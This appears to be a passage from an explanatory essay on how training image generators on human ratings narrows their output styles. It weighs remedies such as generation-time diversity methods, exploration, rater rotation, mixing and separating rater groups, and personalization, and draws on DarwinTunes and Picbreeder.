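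A service can also change how a trained generator produces each picture without retraining it. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) looked inside image generators for the point at which different attempts at the same prompt become alike. A generator refines its starting noise in steps, and at each step its internal layers hold a list of numbers for every region of the picture. Kwon and colleagues found that early in the process, when the overall layout forms, the average of these lists across the picture became nearly the same for every starting noise.

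Their method, DAVE, shrinks that average during roughly the first 15% to 20% of the process and leaves the differences between regions intact. This gives the starting noise more influence on the layout. DAVE needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

The table gives results for 1,000 object names from the ImageNet collection, with ten pictures of each. Precision again measures realism, and the CLIP score measures how well the pictures match the prompt. "Low guidance" is a standard setting that makes a generator follow the prompt less strictly.

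| | Vendi score | Precision | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, normal | 1.71 | 0.860 | 0.295 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, low guidance | 2.05 | 0.814 | 0.286 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, DAVE | 2.33 | 0.809 | 0.290 |
| SANA 1.5, normal | 1.59 | 0.786 | 0.292 |
| SANA 1.5, low guidance | 1.80 | 0.799 | 0.283 |
| SANA 1.5, DAVE | 2.20 | 0.759 | 0.289 |

DAVE increased variety by more than a third for both generators, while reducing precision modestly and prompt matching slightly. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, low guidance, an existing setting, achieved about half that gain. Some methods had much larger drawbacks. CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's internal representation, raised the Vendi score of the generator Flux from 1.88 to 2.69, but its pictures were much less realistic and matched their prompts less well.

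Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, compare the pictures in a batch while the generator is making them. Their method pushes the pictures' internal representations apart, then passes them through the same layer again to bring them back towards what the generator normally produces. Without the second step, the pushing can cause visible flaws. An existing alternative, generating 64 or 128 candidates and keeping a varied set of eight, takes far more computing.

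These results suggest that a generator can often make more kinds of picture than it produces by default, but they don't show that ratings caused the other kinds to be left out. Kwon and colleagues attribute the early convergence to the design of these generators and to how they learn to predict pictures, neither of which requires human preferences.

Generation-time methods immediately widen the range of pictures users see, but they leave the reward model and the generator's training unchanged. If the service switches the method off, the old default returns. These methods can affect later versions of the generator only if people rate the more varied pictures and the developer trains on those ratings.

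How much exploration helps depends on the kind of training. In the large-K curation model, with the same three lighthouse styles and rewards, the generator becomes entirely glossy without exploration. If one in ten of the pictures shown each round comes from a method that makes the three styles equally often, and the next version learns from everything users pick, the generator instead settles at about 86% glossy, 9% painterly and 5% sketches. If the service then stops adding these pictures, sketches fall to about 0.5% within five rounds. Exploration in this form works rather like reference data, except that users have to pick the added pictures before they enter the training set.

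Exploration protects less against narrowing when a developer trains with a reward model. The varied pictures make the reward model's scores more reliable. But the generator then trains on its own outputs, in which sketches are still rare, so even a slight preference against sketches can remove them.

### The cost to users and the patience of raters

Showing a rare style on purpose can save many ratings. If woodcuts win about 60% of their comparisons, it takes roughly 400 comparisons to estimate their reward to within 0.2. If they make up only 0.1% of a service's pictures, getting that many comparisons by chance would take about 200,000 random pairs. But developers don't know in advance which rare styles are worth testing. Testing 50 of them would take 20,000 comparisons for a single prompt, unless the reward model could apply what it learned to other prompts.

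When users rate the pictures they asked for, each exploratory picture replaces one they would probably have liked more. Separate rating sessions avoid this, as when Midjourney asks volunteers to compare deliberately bad or strongly different images, but they shift the burden to the volunteers. Gwern resented spending his time on malformed pictures and repeated attention checks. If other raters also start to favor glossy pictures when they tire, long sessions of unusual pictures could produce worse evidence about them.

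Raters may also reject a style because it is unfamiliar. If raters in the curation example mark sketches down by a further point for this reason, sketches settle at about 1% of the output instead of 5%, even though the service keeps showing them in every round. The ratings would correctly show that people rejected sketches, but not whether those people would have come to like them.

A single round of exploration captures only people's first reaction, and the tests of XPO and of designed queries used simulated raters with fixed preferences, so they could not show whether preferences change with exposure. A service could test whether people come to like woodcuts by showing them to the same people at a steady rate over several rounds. Similar people would see woodcuts only in the last round. If the win rate rose in the first group, but in the second group was no higher than the first group's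 initial rate, the early rejections would partly reflect unfamiliarity, and a developer who dropped woodcuts after the first round would have dropped them too soon.

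## Whether changing the raters counteracts the narrowing

Exploration changes which pictures raters see. A developer can also change who does the rating, in three ways. Rater rotation replaces some or all of the raters between rounds. Mixing lets people with different tastes rate in the same round and trains one generator on all their choices. Separation gives each taste its own generator, or its own profile, which is a record of preferences that adjusts a shared generator. Rotation keeps the generator from learning from the same people every round, but it can remove the favourites of both groups if the groups that take turns have opposed tastes.

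### Two groups that take turns or rate together

The following example applies the large-K formula to two hypothetical groups of raters. Group A gives glossy lighthouses a reward of 1 and sketches 0, and Group B does the reverse. Both groups give a compromise style, such as a neatly shaded drawing, 0.6. Each style starts with a third of the output, and the developer trains only on picks. The table shows the compromise's share in per cent, and also includes the result when people choose from pairs.

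| | Groups alternate | Groups mixed in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 |
| Large K, 10 rounds | 58 | 29 |
| Large K, 20 rounds | 79 | 25 |
| Large K, 40 rounds | 96 | 18 |
| K = 2, 40 rounds | 92 | 77 |

When the groups alternate, each round multiplies a style's share by e^r, where r is the reward from the group rating that round, so the rewards add up in the exponent. After 20 rounds from each group, glossy pictures and sketches each have a total reward of 20, and the compromise has 24. Although neither group likes the compromise best, neither rates it very low, and its lead of 4 makes it about 55 times as common as either favourite.

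When each training set contains equal numbers of picks from both groups, the developer adds the groups' choices instead of multiplying them. Group B's dislike of glossy pictures therefore can't undo group A's picks. Glossy pictures have a weight of e (2.72) for group A and 1 for group B, which averages 1.86. Sketches also average 1.86, while the compromise has a weight of 1.82 for everyone. The compromise therefore loses about 2% relative to the favourites in every round, and after 40 rounds glossy pictures and sketches hold about 41% each.

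The 2% margin is thin. If both groups gave the compromise 0.65 instead of 0.6, its weight would be 1.92 and it would win in the mixed loop too. The break-even reward is 0.62 with mixing and 0.5 with alternation, so mixing changes the winner only when the compromise's reward is between those values. The range is wider when people disagree more strongly. If the favourites had rewards of 3 and 0, the break-even rewards would be 2.36 and 1.5.

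Preserving the favourites also lowers the average picture's value to each person. After 40 rounds of alternation, the average picture is worth 0.60 to a member of either group. In the mixed loop it is worth 0.52, because that person gives a zero to about two pictures in five. But someone who sees four pictures from the mixed loop has an 88% chance of getting at least one of their favourite kind, so mixing looks better if users need only one good picture from each set.

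### Why pairs lose most of the benefit

The last row of the table is more relevant to real services, where people usually choose between two pictures. When raters compare pairs, the compromise takes over even if the groups rate together, although more slowly than if they alternate. Group A prefers glossy pictures to the compromise 60% of the time and group B does 35% of the time, so the compromise wins 52% of the pooled comparisons and its share keeps growing.

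Enthusiasts choosing from a large set can pass over dozens of ordinary pictures to reach the one they love, but in a pair they can pass over only one, so their enthusiasm has less effect on the training set. With four pictures and mixed groups, the compromise still reaches about 60% after 40 rounds. In this example, the compromise stops gaining only when people choose from more than about 11 pictures.

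A developer who trains a single reward model has the same problem whatever K is. The average reward is 0.5 for each favourite and 0.6 for the compromise. After 40 updates, with τ at 1 and the penalty measured from the latest version, the compromise has 96%, exactly as under alternation. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled pairs gives almost the same result, with the compromise 0.094 ahead. The reward model averages the groups' opinions before the exponential is taken, whereas the mixed loop at large K averages their weights afterwards. With a single reward model, the information about how strongly each group likes its favourite is therefore lost before the generator is trained.

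The developer could avoid the narrowing by fitting a separate reward model for each group of raters, predicting which pictures each group would pick from a large set, and training the generator on equal numbers of each group's picks. The developer would need to know which raters belong together, and can't learn this from a dataset that doesn't identify them.

The random variation in Zhao and colleagues' model includes both differences between people and one person's inconsistency. At large K, this variation favours divisive styles, like the neon pictures in the earlier example. If a style's rewards follow a bell curve across raters with a standard deviation of 1, the spread helps the style as much as an extra 0.5 of reward from every rater would. If people disagree equally about every style, though, all styles get the same boost and the winner doesn't change.

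Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for small sets of pictures only when disagreement has the same distribution for every output. Their theory therefore doesn't establish that divisive styles have an advantage on a service that shows two or four pictures, and the pair calculation shows that the advantage can vanish. Their raters also come from the same population in every round, so the model doesn't include rater rotation.

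### How large a group has to be

Lasting groups protect variety in a way that random disagreement doesn't. If large-K picks come from both groups and sketches become rare, members of group B still look for sketches in every set and pick them far more often than chance, so the share of sketches recovers. If group A supplies 60% of the picks and group B 40%, the loop settles at about 72% glossy and 28% sketches.

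This protection fails once one group supplies more than 73% of the picks, and that group's favourite then takes over completely. A group with a fifth of the picks would lose its favourite even though the developer had represented it fairly, so keeping that style would require giving the group more weight than its size justifies. There is no such recovery with pairs. If group A supplied 60% of the choices, the generator would eventually produce only glossy pictures.

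It matters who does most of the rating. In *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, posted before personalization was available, Midjourney offered the top 2,000 raters each day a free hour of fast image generation. It said the ratings helped improve its algorithms and fill its explore page, and warned that people who used bots or pressed buttons at random might lose their accounts.

The reward probably brings in many more ratings, but they may come from an unusual group. An hour of image generation appeals most to people who already make a lot of images with Midjourney, and they have seen more of its house style than anyone else. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 people rate 500 pairs a day and 20,000 others rate 10 each. The 2,000 are 9% of the raters but supply 83% of the ratings. Midjourney hasn't explained how it weights heavy raters, so this is a risk, not an established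 fault. A developer could reduce it by capping how much any one person's ratings count.

During the third V7 rating round, Midjourney asked people who had never filled out its demographic survey to do so, because the answers help it balance the default aesthetics across "all the types of people" in the community. It hasn't published its method, but it could give some raters' choices more weight. If half of the users but only a fifth of the raters came from one region, for example, it could count those raters' choices 2.5 times and everyone else's 0.625 times.

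This weighting corrects for differences in taste only to the extent that they follow demographics. Two people of the same age from the same city may want opposite things from a lighthouse. If the company combines the balanced ratings into one average reward, it estimates the average more accurately, but that average still favours the compromise in the two-group example.

### Fresh raters in place of tired ones

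If tastes are fixed and the new raters come from the same population as the old ones, rotating raters makes no difference beyond chance. The new raters have the same mild preference for golden light, and it compounds as before. Rotation can help only if rating, or using the product, has changed the tastes of those who leave.

In the earlier example, where raters' tastes follow the output, the share of glossy lighthouses rose from 55% to 95% in ten rounds. Replacing all the raters after every round with indifferent people who hadn't seen any of the output would keep the share at 55%. If only half were replaced each time, the share would reach about 67% by round ten and keep rising, because the raters who stayed would retain some of their changed taste.

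The hard part of rotating raters may be finding people who haven't been exposed to the generator's style. A popular service's pictures appear in advertisements, on book covers and in social media feeds, so people who have never used it may already have absorbed its style. If new raters have the same acquired taste as the people they replace, rotation won't counteract the narrowing. Recruiting from the service's own users, as Midjourney does for its rating parties, makes a shared taste more likely.

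Rotating raters could even worsen the narrowing if people get bored of styles they see often. Bored raters vote against whatever is common, and in the earlier calculation that alone kept two styles roughly level. Replacing them with people who still find the common style fresh would remove that effect.

The effect of tiredness is just as uncertain. gwern found that fatigue made it harder to resist the glossy picture, and if that is typical, fresh raters would slow the narrowing. But tired raters may instead click at random, which would slow the loop. If half of the choices were random, a style that would otherwise win 57% of its comparisons would win only 54%. In that case, rested raters would give the developer better data but also make the generator narrow faster.

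When the generator also changes between rounds, changing the raters makes it harder to tell what caused a jump in a style's win rate. A developer can separate the two effects by keeping some of the old panel for an extra round, or by showing both panels the same set of old pairs. The second method is cheaper, but it works only if the old panel isn't already tired of those pairs.

### Two long experiments with human selection

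The closest evidence from long runs comes from two older projects that did not train modern generators. In these projects, people bred music and pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, a music engine with a population of 100 short audio loops that reproduced and mutated. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people rated the loops. Each time listeners had rated 20 loops, the best 10 reproduced and the worst 10 died. All the ratings fed a single population, so different listeners' ratings were mixed with no separation.

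The loops quickly became more musical, partly through more pleasing chords and rhythms. Listeners later compared loops from different generations side by side. Average appeal had risen rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

It would be natural to blame the plateau on conflicting tastes, but MacCallum and colleagues found a different main cause. They used the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

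change in average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

If listeners pick parents that score 5 points above average, but the offspring score 5 points below their parents, the average doesn't change even though listeners are as selective as before. The researchers attributed the plateau mostly to this kind of loss, because the loops passed on their qualities less faithfully over time. Appeal also doesn't measure variety, so DarwinTunes is weak evidence for or against narrowing.

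The choice of raters may have affected how the music changed. The review *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* notes that the loops approached the harmonies and rhythms commonly found pleasing in Western pop. A commentary in The Conversation argued that both the online raters and the chord-detection software leaned towards Western pop, and proposed running the experiment with listeners from other cultures. That would test whether changing the raters changes the music. If it did, the Western sound would reflect the original panel more than any general human preference.

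Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, accommodated conflicting tastes by letting users develop the same picture in different directions (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions, and selected the ones they liked. The program combined and mutated the selected networks to make the next 15. When the user was satisfied, they published the result, and anyone else could start a new branch from it without replacing the original.

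In its first three years, the site collected over 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them were branches of earlier ones. The researchers made 827 themselves. The site had over 500 registered users, though people could also publish anonymously. Stanley's later presentation in *The Picbreeder Experiment* gives totals of almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

Branching also worked as a form of rater turnover. Earlier research had found that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations of this kind of task. On Picbreeder, a published picture had an average of 151 generations behind it, about 20 from its last user's session and the rest from nearly ten earlier series. Of the top-rated pictures, 98% had taken more than 20 generations.

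Letting new users take over a picture therefore allowed selection to continue for much longer than one person would have kept going. It did little to make people like the results more, since the correlation between a picture's total generations and its average rating was only 0.09. The new users also chose which picture to continue, unlike replacement raters whom a company assigns to whatever its generator makes.

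Secretan and colleagues contrast this with the Living Image Project, which bred pictures with similar software but pooled everyone's votes. It limited each person to 25 votes a day and needed 300 votes for each generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed only 25 generations. The researchers argue that pooling makes it hard to reach anything recognisable, because users want different things and the average may please none of them. The two-group calculation partly supports this, but in that calculation the compromise gives the average person more than the mixed output does. The comparison between the projects also isn't controlled, because Living Image was so slow that it might have produced little of interest even if the voters had all agreed.

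A few people dominated Picbreeder too. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of the total, published over half of the top-rated pictures, and one person published over 2,500 pictures. Picbreeder kept every published picture, so their activity could only add to the collection, whereas in a shared generator it could eliminate everyone else's favourites.

Keeping unpopular pictures proved useful because most top-rated pictures did not come from top-rated parents. Top-rated pictures did have more top-rated offspring, with an average of 0.37 compared with 0.09 for all pictures.

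But the archive also limits what Picbreeder can show about generators. Its variety could not shrink because nothing disappeared from it, whereas training a shared generator on one group's picks can change what it makes for another group. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) describes a system somewhat closer to today's tools, which uses evolution guided by people's collective choices to search among the pictures that an already trained image generator can make. This search can find unusual pictures without training the generator to favour them.

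None of these projects compares a loop that keeps its raters with one that replaces them, so they provide no direct evidence on whether replacing raters helps. A trial would need at least three copies of the same generator. One would keep its panel throughout. The other two would get new panels each round, one drawn from the same population as the first panel and the other from people who had seen little of the generator's work. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of having rated earlier rounds, including fatigue. Comparing the second and third would show whether exposure to the generator's work outside the panel matters.

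### A separate profile for each taste

Separation, in which each group's picks train only that group's generator, avoids the compromise. In the two-group example, group A's generator would make 98% glossy pictures after ten large-K rounds, and group B's would make 98% sketches. The average picture would be worth nearly 1 to the person who asked for it, far more than under alternation or mixing.

The platform would keep two styles, but each user would see almost only one. That suits users who know what they like, but not those who want to be surprised. Both generators would also stop producing the compromise style, even though everyone rather liked it. If tastes follow what people see, each group would grow more attached to its own style and find the other's stranger.

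Training a separate generator for every taste is expensive, and each generator learns from only part of the ratings. Personalization instead adds a profile for each user to a shared generator, as Midjourney now does by default. How well this works depends on what the shared generator can still make.

If the shared generator comes from 40 rounds of alternation, 96% of its lighthouses are the compromise and just under 2% are glossy. A strong profile for a member of group A, equivalent to an ideal update with τ at 0.1, raises glossy pictures to exactly half of what that person sees. After 80 rounds of alternation, the same profile would raise them only to about 2%, because the shared generator would make so few of them. If the shared generator had instead come from 40 rounds of the mixed large-K loop, the profile would make over 99% of the pictures glossy.

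A profile can therefore hide the shared generator's narrowing for a while, because users with a profile keep getting pictures they like, while everyone else gets the default. The company could detect the narrowing by measuring the generator with profiles switched off, or by checking whether profiles need increasingly strong settings to produce the same style.
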